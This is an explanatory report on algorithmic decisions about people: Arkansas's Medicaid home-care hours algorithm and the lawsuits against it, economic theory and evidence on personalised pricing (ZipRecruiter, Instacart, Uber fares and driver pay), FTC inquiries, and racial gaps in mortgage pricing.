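Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, has the most protective of these rules. The official text, eCFR's *§ 431.201 Definitions*, counts a reduction in services as an "action", just as it does a termination or an increase in what the person must pay. The agency generally has to send a notice at least ten days before taking an action. If the person appeals in time, the agency must keep the services unchanged until after a hearing.

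A change to Arkansas's Medicaid programme tested these rules. The programme pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses decided how many hours each person got until January 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm. The algorithm used a nurse's answers to more than 280 questions to put each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool. One argument for such a tool is that two nurses can give different hours to people with the same needs.

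The department's review that May found that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide from the lawyers who sued the state. Others gained hours, but the department gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could.

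Two of the people who lost hours were Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy. The new system cut Jacobs from 46 hours a week to 35 and Ledgerwood from 56 to 32, Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Because the new hours were lower than those in their old care plans, both were entitled to a notice and a hearing without having to prove how much care a person in their condition should get. Both appealed, which put the cuts on hold, and Ledgerwood won because the department had not adequately explained the reduction.

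Jacobs then won in federal court on the same ground. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ordered the department to explain cuts in plain terms, with specific references to its method and to the person's health. But the court dismissed her separate claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, so the state could keep using its algorithm if it explained the cuts better.

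Ledgerwood and six others then sued in state court, arguing that the department had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. They alleged an average cut of 43 per cent, and the Arkansas Supreme Court kept their hours in place while the case went on, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the trial judge barred the state from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it later the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

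Arkansas moved to a different assessment system in 2019, and new disputes over care followed. The Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022) concerned three people who had each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week. The department ended one person's care and reduced the others' while their appeals were pending, which the rules forbid. They went without help for two to three months. The department called this a mistake. It settled for $460,000 in 2023 and agreed to continue benefits automatically whenever someone appeals in time, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). Courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Carolina have also blocked cuts that came with poor explanations, and a lawsuit in Nebraska challenges another algorithm that cuts home care.

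Last year's hours make a good baseline because both sides already have the number, but they don't help a new applicant. If the algorithm gave her 32 hours where a nurse would have given her 56, she would have no earlier plan to compare it with and no higher level of care to keep during an appeal. The baseline also shows no reduction when someone's illness gets worse but her hours stay the same. And last year's figure may have been too high or too low.

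### Where the baselines run out

Credit, insurance and benefits laws work best where the terms are written down and a regulated organisation must compare them. A borrower does not have to suspect that she is paying more than others, because the lender must identify her and notify her in writing. Most sellers have no such duty. A shopper who sees a sofa's price on her phone and closes the page has made no application, and she usually has no earlier price to compare it with.

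The credit and insurance rules also don't cover price increases that apply to everyone. If lender B had added its half point to all 10,000 loans, nobody would have got better terms than anyone else, and the lender would have owed no risk-based pricing notices. Regulation B excludes changes to a whole class of accounts. An insurer that raises every premium by 10 per cent is not basing the increase on anyone's credit report.

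In the second Arkansas lawsuit, the judge stopped the algorithm across the state because a public agency has to give notice before it adopts that kind of rule. The judge did not decide whether any one person's hours were wrong. A private lender, by contrast, can change its pricing formula without telling its customers.

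## How do algorithms set personal prices, and who gains or loses?

A seller with enough data can offer each customer a different price. Its software collects information about a customer, such as where she lives, what she has bought before or what she typed into a sign-up form. It then uses the behaviour of earlier customers to estimate how likely someone like her is to buy at each price, and chooses the price with the highest expected profit. The seller later compares the predicted sales with the actual ones and updates the estimates.

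To choose the price, the software looks for the one that makes this product as large as possible:

(price − cost) × probability that the customer buys at that price

A higher price earns more from each sale but makes a sale less likely. Suppose an item costs $20 to supply, and the software compares three prices for two customers, Alice and Beth.

| Price | Profit if she buys | Alice: chance of buying | Alice: expected profit | Beth: chance of buying | Beth: expected profit |
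|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $20 | 70% | $14 | 90% | $18 |
| $60 | $40 | 30% | $12 | 80% | $32 |
| $80 | $60 | 10% | $6 | 60% | $36 |

The seller's expected profit is highest, at $50 in total, when it charges Alice $40 and Beth $80. If it had to charge them both the same price, it would choose $60 and expect a profit of $44. The software can't predict exactly what either woman would pay, and at $80 there is a 40 per cent chance that Beth won't buy.

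Personal data can change either the estimated cost or the estimated chance of a sale in this formula. A lender's estimated cost is higher, for example, for a borrower who is likely to default. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, objects much less to prices that follow cost, because they can stop customers who cost less to serve from subsidising those who cost more. Lender B's extra half point, which neither cost nor risk justified, could have come from an estimate of what borrowers would tolerate. Bar-Gill adds that employers can set wages the same way, by offering each worker just over the least that the worker would accept.

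Many pricing algorithms do not set personal prices. Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024) surveyed 71 pricing managers, mostly at large companies, for *Algorithmic Pricing*. Two thirds of the managers worked for a company that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. The most common inputs were the company's own costs and its past revenue or profit. Only a little over half of the companies used data on customers' past behaviour. Managers also limit what the software can do. One chain of gift shops in zoos and museums restricts price differences between similar products, so its software cannot charge $10 for a toy raccoon and $90 for a toy penguin.

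### Four buyers and one seller

Whether buyers gain from personal prices depends on how finely the seller can tell them apart and how it groups them. Suppose a seller with no costs and no competitors faces four buyers, who would pay at most $10, $8, $6 and $4. The table compares four ways of pricing. In the last two, the seller knows each buyer's group but cannot tell buyers within a group apart.

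| What the seller knows | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Buyers served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | $6 for everyone | $18 | $6 | 3 |
| Each buyer's limit | $10, $8, $6, $4 | $28 | $0 | 4 |
| Groups {10, 6} and {8, 4} | $6 and $4 | $20 | $8 | 4 |
| Groups {10, 4} and {8, 6} | $10 and $6 | $22 | $2 | 3 |

With the groups {10, 6} and {8, 4}, the seller and buyers overall both do better than under a single price. The seller charges the first group $6, because two sales at $6 earn more than one at $10. In the second group, one sale at $8 and two sales at $4 both earn $8, and the table's figures are based on the seller picking the lower price. If it picked $8 instead, consumer surplus would be $4 and the $4 buyer would go without.

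Splitting buyers into the groups {10, 4} and {8, 6} leaves them much worse off. In the first group, the seller earns more from one sale at $10 than from two at $4, so the $4 buyer still gets nothing and the $10 buyer loses her whole surplus.

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, proved that, depending on how a market is divided into groups, a single seller's prices can produce any combination of profit and consumer surplus that meets three conditions. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because nobody pays more than her limit. Profit cannot be lower than under the best single price, because the seller could always charge that price instead. Profit and consumer surplus together cannot exceed what the item is worth to all the buyers, minus the cost of supplying it. In the example, profit must be at least $18 and the total at most $28, so consumer surplus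 can be anything from $0 to $10.

Consumer surplus can reach $10 only in a larger market, because the seller has to split up buyers who have the same limit. Bergemann and colleagues first form a low-price group from everyone with the lowest limit, then add just enough other buyers that the seller earns the same from the group at the low price as at the old single price. With three buyers at each limit, or twelve in all, this group gets all three $4 buyers and two from each higher limit. The seller can sell to all nine at $4 or to six of them at $6, and earns $36 either way. If it charges this group $4 and the other three buyers $6, it makes a profit of $54, the same as it would earn from a single price of $6. Consumer surplus rises from $18 to $30, which is $10 for every four buyers.

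A seller has no reason to choose this division, since it earns nothing extra from it and would prefer data that moved it towards perfect personal prices. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a company selling customer data to producers would want to sell as much as possible, but one under pressure from regulators might release data selectively to help consumers. Many people would also find the division arbitrary, because two of the $10 buyers pay $4 while the third pays $6. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, has since found a mistake in a secondary claim of Bergemann and colleagues' paper, but the theorem still holds.

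### Personal prices at ZipRecruiter

Under the theorem, personal prices can help or hurt buyers, so the effect has to be measured in each market. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) measured it in 2015 at ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. The customers studied were small businesses, typically with fewer than 50 employees, and the standard fee was $99.

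In the first experiment, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices, chosen at random, between $19 and $399. The share who subscribed was 36 per cent at $19, 24 per cent at $99 and 11 per cent at $399. Dubé and Misra then estimated how the response to price varied with what each business had entered when it registered, such as the job's location, its category and whether it came with medical benefits. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so the most profitable price was the one with the highest expected revenue.

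| Pricing | Expected profit per prospective customer | Consumer surplus per prospective customer | Share who subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price, $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 | 12% |
| Personal prices, $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 | 12% |
| Personal prices, no higher than $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 | 13% |

Compared with the best single price, $327, unrestricted personal prices would raise profit by 19 per cent and cut consumer surplus by 25 per cent. The company would gain about $7.50 per prospective customer, and customers would lose about $24. Yet 63 per cent of the businesses would be offered a price below $327. The losses would fall on a minority offered very high prices, who tended to be larger businesses with full-time jobs and good benefits. Small businesses hiring part-time staff tended to get lower prices.

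Dubé and Misra calculated a measure of welfare that gives much more weight to the customers with the least to gain, and it rose by 39 per cent under the personal prices. Someone who cares more about those customers could therefore prefer the personal prices.

The 25 per cent fall in consumer surplus is partly guesswork, because about a quarter of the recommended prices were higher than any price in the experiment. ZipRecruiter's managers were unlikely to charge more than $499, partly because they worried about annoying customers. With prices capped at $499, consumer surplus falls by only 2 per cent and profit still rises by 8 per cent. Dubé and Misra do not claim that a cap would work as well elsewhere or that other companies would adopt one.

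Dubé and Misra then tested the capped personal prices in an experiment with about 5,300 new prospective customers, some of whom saw a price of $99 or $249 instead. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices, close to the model's predictions. The gain from personal prices over $249 was less certain than the gain from $249 over $99. Dubé and Misra put the chance that personal prices really did bring in more than $249 at 87 per cent.

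The finding that most customers would pay less depends on a baseline of $327, which ZipRecruiter had never charged. Every personal price in the model was higher than the $99 it did charge, and the median was $277, nearly three times the old fee. Dubé and Misra defend their baseline by arguing that a maturing company would have learned what its customers would pay and raised its price anyway. That is reasonable, since ZipRecruiter did raise its price to $249 soon after the first experiment. But measured against $249, even the capped personal prices reduce consumer surplus by 11 per cent.

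Most of the extra profit came from raising the price for everyone rather than from personalisation. The first experiment had shown ZipRecruiter that its $99 price was too low to maximise profit, and moving to the best single price would raise expected profit by 55 per cent. A rule against personal prices would still have allowed that price rise.

Dubé and Misra also calculated what would happen if the company could use only some of its data to set prices. In all 62 combinations they tried, consumer surplus was lower than under the best single price. Customers kept 1.4 per cent more surplus when the company used all six types of data than when it had to leave out the benefits on offer, the number of vacancies and whether the work was full-time. A privacy rule that removes the wrong data could therefore make personal prices slightly worse for customers.

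### When sellers compete for each customer

The four-buyer example has only one seller, and Dubé and Misra also treat ZipRecruiter as if it had no competitors. Competition can reverse the result. *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (Rhodes and Zhou, 2024) models a market where every seller knows what each buyer would pay for each product and can make her a personal offer.

Suppose two brands of running shoe each cost $10 to make, and both sell for $20 when everyone pays the same price. Ana values the first brand at $40 and the second at $35. With personal prices, the second seller would go as low as $10 to win her, giving her a surplus of $25. The first seller has to match that surplus, so it can charge her only $15. Ben also values the first brand at $40, but the second fits him badly and is worth only $12 to him. Even at $10, the second brand would give him a surplus of only $2, so the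 first seller can charge him $38.

Personal prices help people who would be nearly as happy with another product and hurt people who strongly prefer one. Rhodes and Zhou point out that the rich may not pay more. A wealthy buyer who would pay a lot for either brand gets a low price because both sellers compete for her, while a poor buyer with only one realistic option could pay a high price.

Personal pricing helps buyers as a group and hurts sellers if nearly everyone would buy at a single price anyway. This result requires weak preferences for one seller over another to be more common than strong ones, which Rhodes and Zhou consider a standard assumption. Sellers can no longer charge easily tempted customers as much as loyal ones, and the easily tempted customers outnumber the loyal ones.

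The result can reverse when a single price would leave many people without the product. In a simulation with two sellers and bell-shaped valuations, personal prices raised profits once the single price shut out about 15 per cent of buyers, and reduced total consumer surplus once it shut out about 24 per cent. Between those points, sellers and buyers as a group both gained. With two other common distributions of valuations, buyers as a group began to lose at 18 and 29 per cent.

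One reason is that when costs are high, many buyers value only one of the products at more than it costs to make. The other seller cannot profitably compete for these buyers, so the seller they prefer can charge them the most they would pay. Higher costs also affect buyers who have a second option, because sellers competing for them pass on any cost increase in full under personal pricing but absorb some of it under a single price.

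Buyers can do worst of all when only some sellers have the data. Rhodes and Zhou give the example of Amazon, which knows far more about its shoppers than the small retailers selling similar products on its site do. A seller with data can use targeted low prices to attract people who would have been happier with a competitor's product. Where most people buy anyway, Rhodes and Zhou suggest that making the data-rich seller share its data, or stopping it from personalising prices, could help consumers.

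### Pricing people's mistakes

All these calculations assume that buyers know what a product is worth to them. Dubé and Misra, for example, infer customers' surplus from how they respond to prices, so they would overstate the gain to a business that expected to find more good candidates than it did.

Bar-Gill argues that this assumption hides the most serious harm. He imagines two people who would each go to a health club at most once a month. One knows this, but the other believes he will go every week, so he is willing to pay much more, although the membership is worth no more to him.

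Suppose a monthly visit to a club is worth $10 to each person, but while realistic customers would pay $10 a month for membership, optimistic ones would pay $40. Each membership costs the club $5 to provide. If nine people in ten are realistic, the club's best single price is $10. The optimist pays that too, so his mistake costs him nothing, because the realistic customers keep the price down. If personal pricing lets the club identify him, it charges him $40 for something worth $10, and he loses $30 every month.

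With perfect personal prices, a buyer who judges a product's value correctly gains nothing, and one who overestimates it ends up with a loss. Bar-Gill adds that sales to buyers who overestimate can also waste resources, since these buyers will purchase things that cost more to produce than they are worth to them.

A seller can charge optimistic customers more without intending to exploit anyone. The pricing formula uses only the probability of a sale, so it cannot distinguish an optimist from someone who really will use the club every week. If people who sign up in early January tend to accept high prices, the software will learn to charge more in January, whatever the reason.

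Bar-Gill and colleagues expect algorithms to make this problem worse, because sellers can now identify which customers lack information or judge badly. They accept that algorithms may also discriminate by race and sex, but think algorithms will often reduce such discrimination in consumer markets. They want policymakers to address prices based on customers' mistakes as well as discrimination by race and sex.

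Competition gives an optimist some protection. If two clubs each spend $15 a month per member, and he overestimates the value of both equally, they will compete the price down to about $15. He still pays $15 for a membership worth $10, but he loses $5 instead of $30. If he overestimates only one club, perhaps because of its advertising, competition helps him much less.

### Do personal prices let more people buy?

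Defenders of personal pricing reply that it lets people buy things they would be priced out of if everyone paid the same. CCIA, a technology trade association, says that personal pricing in practice is closer to offering discounts to price-sensitive customers, who are often poorer, than to charging each customer the most they would pay. It adds that many stores are unsure what a customer would pay, so they deliberately charge less than their best guess.

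A seller that is unsure how much a customer will pay may charge less than its best guess. Suppose an item costs the seller $20, and the most a customer will pay is somewhere between $60 and $100, with every amount equally likely. The seller's best guess is $80, but at that price it would lose half its sales and earn $30 on average. At $60 it is sure to make $40. So it charges $60, and the average customer pays $20 less than they would have accepted. That gap will shrink as software gets better at estimating what each customer will pay.

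The claim about access has less support. Personal prices let the $4 buyer in the four-buyer example get the item, but if the seller knows her limit exactly, she pays the full $4 and gains nothing. At ZipRecruiter, about 12 per cent of businesses would subscribe under either the best single price or unrestricted personal prices, because lower prices would attract some customers and higher prices would drive others away. With the $499 cap, the share would be 13 per cent, so limiting the highest prices would do more for access than personalisation alone.

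Rhodes and Zhou's results also pose a problem for CCIA. Personal prices bring in the most new buyers in markets where a single price shuts many people out, but buyers as a group are also most likely to lose in those markets. The new buyers pay close to the most they would accept, while many existing customers pay more than before.

Being priced out can benefit people who overestimate a product's value. Suppose the buyer willing to pay $4 is mistaken and the item is worth only $1 to her. A single price of $6 keeps her from buying it. A personal price of $4 improves her access to the item, but she loses $3 by buying it.

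The reply is right about some customers, though. A personal discount helps a person with little money who knows what she is buying, provided the price is below the most she would pay. It can also help someone who underestimates a useful product and would otherwise go without, though Bar-Gill thinks overestimates are more likely in these markets. In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill accepts price adjustments that let more people buy at a price that suits what they want and can afford. He objects when a customer pays more only because she has made a bigger mistake.

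Regulators would find it hard to tell the two cases apart, since both kinds of customer are willing to pay. In *Algorithmic Harm*, a response to critics of their book of the same name, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) discuss the costs of forbidding personalisation and the practical difficulty of their own proposals. In his earlier paper, Bar-Gill suggested personal price caps, set to cancel out each customer's mistake. To set one for the optimist at the health club, a regulator would need to know how often he will exercise.

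Bar-Gill's other suggestion is to make sellers tell each customer how much he is likely to benefit. A health club could do this relatively easily because it already has records of how often its members come. Before a new customer agreed to a price, the club could show him how often people like him visited in their first year.

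## How much do prices and pay vary from person to person in practice?

Shoppers who check at the same time often see different prices for the same groceries or ride. Outsiders have measured some of these gaps fairly well, but they know much less about how often data about the shopper causes the gaps, because prices can also differ for other reasons.

| | What decides the price | What shoppers see if they check at the same moment |
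|---|---|---|
| Random price test | Chance | Different prices, unrelated to who the shoppers are |
| Dynamic pricing | Demand, supply or rivals' prices | The same price |
| Personalised pricing | Data about the shopper | Different prices that follow some fact about the shoppers |

A seller can combine these practices. ZipRecruiter, for example, used the results of a random price test to work out personal prices.

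### What the FTC learned from companies that sell pricing tools

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing software or advice to describe their products and clients. FTC staff published early findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey (FTC, 2025). The six had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies and online casinos. Some of their tools set prices for a group of stores. Others determine which customers get a discount or which products a customer sees first, using data such as location, past purchases and how far the customer scrolls down a page.

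Several of the companies claimed that their tools increase revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several claimed gains in profit margins of 1 to 4 per cent. A client could get such gains by charging more, selling more or cutting costs, so the figures don't measure how much customers overpay.

The staff did not show how many of the 250 clients set prices from personal data, or what any customer paid as a result. Their examples were hypothetical, such as a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because it expects them to buy anyway. Some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individual prices.

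Two of the five commissioners voted against releasing the findings. One of them, Ferguson (2025), explained his vote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He had supported the study but complained that the staff were publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". That description is fair, because the documents are good evidence that sellers can buy tools for personalising prices but weak evidence about how sellers use them.

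### Random price tests on Instacart

Instacart, a US grocery delivery app, shows prices for particular stores, so volunteers can look up the same store at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive think tank, tried this in September 2025 for *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), with Consumer Reports, which tests products, and More Perfect Union, a journalism non-profit. In each of five sessions, volunteers chose the same Safeway or Target store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 sent complete and correct records, an average of fewer than 40 per store.

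Volunteers saw more than one price for 74 per cent of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five different prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Basket totals differed by about 7 per cent, less than the typical gap for a single item, partly because someone who saw a high price for eggs might see a low one for peanut butter.

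Groundwork Collaborative calculated that a 7 per cent price gap could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The figure compares a household that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random and changed the groups from time to time, few households would lose close to that much.

Whether anyone overpaid also depends on the standard price. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62 per cent of volunteers saw a box of crackers at $4.89, the highest price, and 8 per cent saw it at $3.99, the lowest. If the standard price was $4.89, the lower prices were discounts and nobody was overcharged, but if it was $3.99, nearly everyone was overcharged. Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price, which fits a standard price of $4.89 for these crackers.

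The researchers checked whether age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart explained who saw higher prices, and found no meaningful differences. That supports Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to the tests at random and used no personal data. But the study had so few shoppers per store that the researchers could easily have missed a personal mark-up of 1 or 2 per cent.

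Instacart also said that retailers set and control their own prices on the app, and that only ten retailers took part in the tests. But Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and tested how large to make that charge.

A random price test can hurt shoppers even if it treats them all fairly, because the seller can use the results to raise the price for everyone, as ZipRecruiter did. Instacart advertised its testing software as a way for grocers to increase sales by 1 to 3 per cent and the profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 per cent.

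Instacart ended all tests of item prices on 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the findings came out. Those tests apparently used no personal data. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. They and food brands can also still test discounts on different customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Instacart had told the researchers that brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

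### Different fares for the same ride

Rides are harder to compare than groceries because fares can change within seconds. For Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), 174 volunteers looked up fares on 30 routes, half on Uber and half on Lyft. They checked each route within about six minutes of one another, often within the same minute. On the median route, the highest group of prices was 42.4 per cent above the lowest.

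Uber replied in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that more than 80 per cent of the original fares in the data it had seen were within 5 per cent of the median for their route. Both figures can be true, because Consumer Reports compared the highest and lowest fares, while Uber counted those near the median. Uber's figure also excludes discounts, which caused much of the variation.

In Phoenix, for instance, 18 volunteers recorded an Uber fare at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, the fares ranged from about $55 to $60, a gap of 9 per cent. After discounts, they ranged from $41.21 to $56.96, a gap of 38 per cent. Uber and Lyft both deny using personal data to set base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this. But both companies acknowledge using personal data to choose who gets discounts.

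Uber offered several explanations for the differences in base fares. Phones side by side can report slightly different locations, and the app holds a fare for a while after showing it, so two screenshots from the same minute can show fares set at different times. The test may also have looked like a surge in demand. That last explanation is less convincing because CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* reported similar results with only eight people in a Los Angeles conference room, and eight requests are unlikely to change fares much in so large a city.

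Consumer Reports could not rule out the other explanations, because it had no data on where drivers were or how the apps had planned each route. Its test shows that riders pay different fares for nearly the same trip, but not how much of the difference comes from personal data.

Some of the discounts may have been fictitious. One volunteer saw a fare reduced from $82.08 to $65.95, while 40 others on the same route saw fares within a few cents of $65.95. Consumer Reports put 12.4 per cent of advertised discounts in this category. Uber replied that a route has no true baseline because each request has its own price. M. Keith Chen, an economist who helped design Uber's surge pricing, disagreed, telling Consumer Reports that the clusters of identical fares did reveal a baseline. He is probably right, given that 41 people were quoted almost the same fare.

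### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Outsiders have better data on pay because UK privacy law lets people demand a copy of the data that a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, made such requests on behalf of 258 Uber drivers, most of them in London. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed the data, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

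Uber used to base fares on time and distance and keep a fixed share, which had risen from 20 to 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share differs from trip to trip.

| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
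| Average hourly pay, excluding that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after. They are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. Pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting time counts as work and by 3 per cent if it does not, so most of the loss came from longer waits between jobs. Some drivers blamed the waits on Uber's recruitment of new drivers. That recruitment would have lowered their hourly pay under the old fares too.

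Uber's average share per trip stayed the same even though it kept more money from each hour of driving, because it took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose it takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare. Its average share per trip is 25 per cent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid. With a fixed share of 25 per cent, it would keep £12.50.

Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

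Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures, that its average share had been stable for several years, and that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). The study's unchanged mean supports Uber's claim about the average. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the drivers had volunteered through a campaigning organisation and were a tiny part of a UK workforce of about 100,000. They also acknowledge that comparing before and after cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

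### Do companies personalise pay?

Law professor Veena Dubal coined the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for paying people different hourly wages for the same work, using formulas that draw on data about each worker and keep changing. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), based on several years of fieldwork with drivers, she argues that companies use such pay to control workers, perhaps offering each of them as little as they are likely to accept. She also objects to the uncertainty, and compares this kind of work to gambling. In *The House Always Wins*, she describes a driver named Domingo who depends on bonuses to get by, but in some weeks Uber offers him none while his friends get one. The think tank Equitable Growth says that making drivers employees would not necessarily stop algorithmic wage discrimination, because Uber could still personalise pay above the minimum wage.

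Dubal's interviews are good evidence of how unpredictable pay affects drivers, but the drivers know no more than she does about the formula that sets it. Public radio station WFDD (2023) described two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, but one was offered slightly more. They could only guess why. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. That could mean paying two drivers differently for the same trip, or just sending each driver the trips they prefer.

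Binns and colleagues also tried to predict the pay for each trip from more than 60 variables, such as its distance, duration and time of day. Models trained on data from before dynamic pricing mostly predicted pay badly afterwards, so drivers could no longer rely on experience to judge what a trip would pay. But a model trained on 2024 trips explained 89 per cent of the variation in pay that year. Distance and duration probably account for much of this, and a personal adjustment of a few per cent could easily be hidden in the unexplained variation.

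### What outsiders cannot see

A shopper sees only her own price, so she cannot tell whether it is unusual without knowing what other people were offered at the same moment. Many apps block software that would collect those prices automatically. Consumer Reports relied on volunteers and screenshots instead. Uber forbids its drivers from asking passengers about the fare.

After Consumer Reports gave Uber anonymised data from its test, Uber said it had matched the data to the volunteers and found three mistakes, including one person who had looked up pre-booked rides. Consumer Reports removed the faulty prices, and the median gap fell from 49.8 to 42.4 per cent. The correction improved the study and showed how much a few screenshots can change a measure based on extremes. Uber has all these prices in its own records and could check the volunteers' data against them, but Consumer Reports had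 no way to check Uber's explanation.

Requests under privacy law give researchers some of a company's own records, but only for the people who ask. The requests can take a long time, and Worker Info Exchange often needed complaints to regulators or help from lawyers to get a reply. Even then, about a year of data on Uber's share was missing because the company had changed what one of the fields recorded.

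Even complete records of past prices would not show what caused them. To find out, someone has to rerun the pricing software without the personal data, as GEICO did with credit scores, and usually only the company can do that.

### How strong is the evidence on personal data?

There is strong evidence that companies use personal data to choose who gets discounts, since many say they do. There is much less evidence that consumer businesses outside credit and insurance use that data to set the base price. ZipRecruiter is a well-documented case of a company doing so, but its customers were other businesses.

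According to the industry, individual prices are uncommon. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), written in consultation with companies, reports that personalisation most often means targeted discounts and loyalty programmes. Retailers may also sort customers into segments as broad as "teachers" or as narrow as new parents on a certain income who buy groceries online. The survey by Spann and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms use costs and past revenue more often than customer data.

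This view is probably right about how most sellers set prices, but a discount can have the same effect as a personal price. The seller who wanted to charge Alice $40 and Beth $80 could list the item at $80 and send Alice a half-price coupon. Nobody would pay more than the listed price, but Beth would pay $20 more than the $60 the seller would have charged them both without personal data. To tell whether a discount scheme helps customers overall, a researcher would have to know what the listed price would have been without it.

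The FTC is now asking sellers for this kind of information. Ferguson, its chair since 2025, announced the inquiry in October 2026. The FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, Instacart, Walmart and Delta, to explain how they use personal data in pricing (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). Those that use gig workers must also explain how they adjust each worker's pay. The companies the FTC questioned in 2024 mostly sold tools and advice, whereas these nine have records of what they charged their own customers.

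## Can terms be discriminatory when approvals are not?

A lender can approve two groups equally often and still charge one of them more. Suppose it approves 90 per cent of applicants in each group for a 30-year mortgage of $300,000. It charges the first group 6.0 per cent interest and the second 6.3 per cent, although both are equally likely to repay. A borrower in the second group pays about $58 a month more, or $21,000 over the life of the loan.

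The four-fifths test, a common US screening test for discrimination, would not flag this disparity. Under the test, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate and looks for a ratio below 0.8. The two groups of borrowers are approved at the same rate, so the ratio is 1. Applying the test to interest rates would not flag the disparity either, because 6.0 divided by 6.3 is 0.95. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the second group paid more than 7.5 per cent, which would cost each borrower at least $299 a month extra.

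The test is lenient even on refusals when most applicants succeed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models in mortgage underwriting, reports that US lenders denied conventional home purchase loans to 16.6 per cent of Black applicants and 5.8 per cent of non-Hispanic white applicants in 2023. Black applicants were nearly three times as likely to be refused. But 83.4 per cent of them avoided refusal, compared with 94.2 per cent of white applicants, and the resulting ratio of 0.89 passes the test.

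### Do minority borrowers pay more for mortgages?

A higher rate may reflect a higher risk of default, so researchers look for loans on which the lender bears no such risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy mortgages from lenders and take over the risk. They set their fee using a grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the value of the home. The lender pays the same fee for two borrowers in the same cell, even if one is more likely to default, so if one is charged a higher rate, risk to the lender can't be the reason.

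*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used this approach. It found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more than other borrowers of equal risk, both on loans backed by these companies and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). It estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year. The law professor Talia Gillis, in *"Price Discrimination" Discrimination* (2025), gives the gap in that study as 2 to 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On a $300,000 loan, that is $60 to $150 in the first year, compared with $900 for the 30-basis-point gap in the invented example.

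The study also compared ordinary lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely heavily on software. The two groups had similar gaps on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but fintech lenders had smaller gaps on FHA-insured loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

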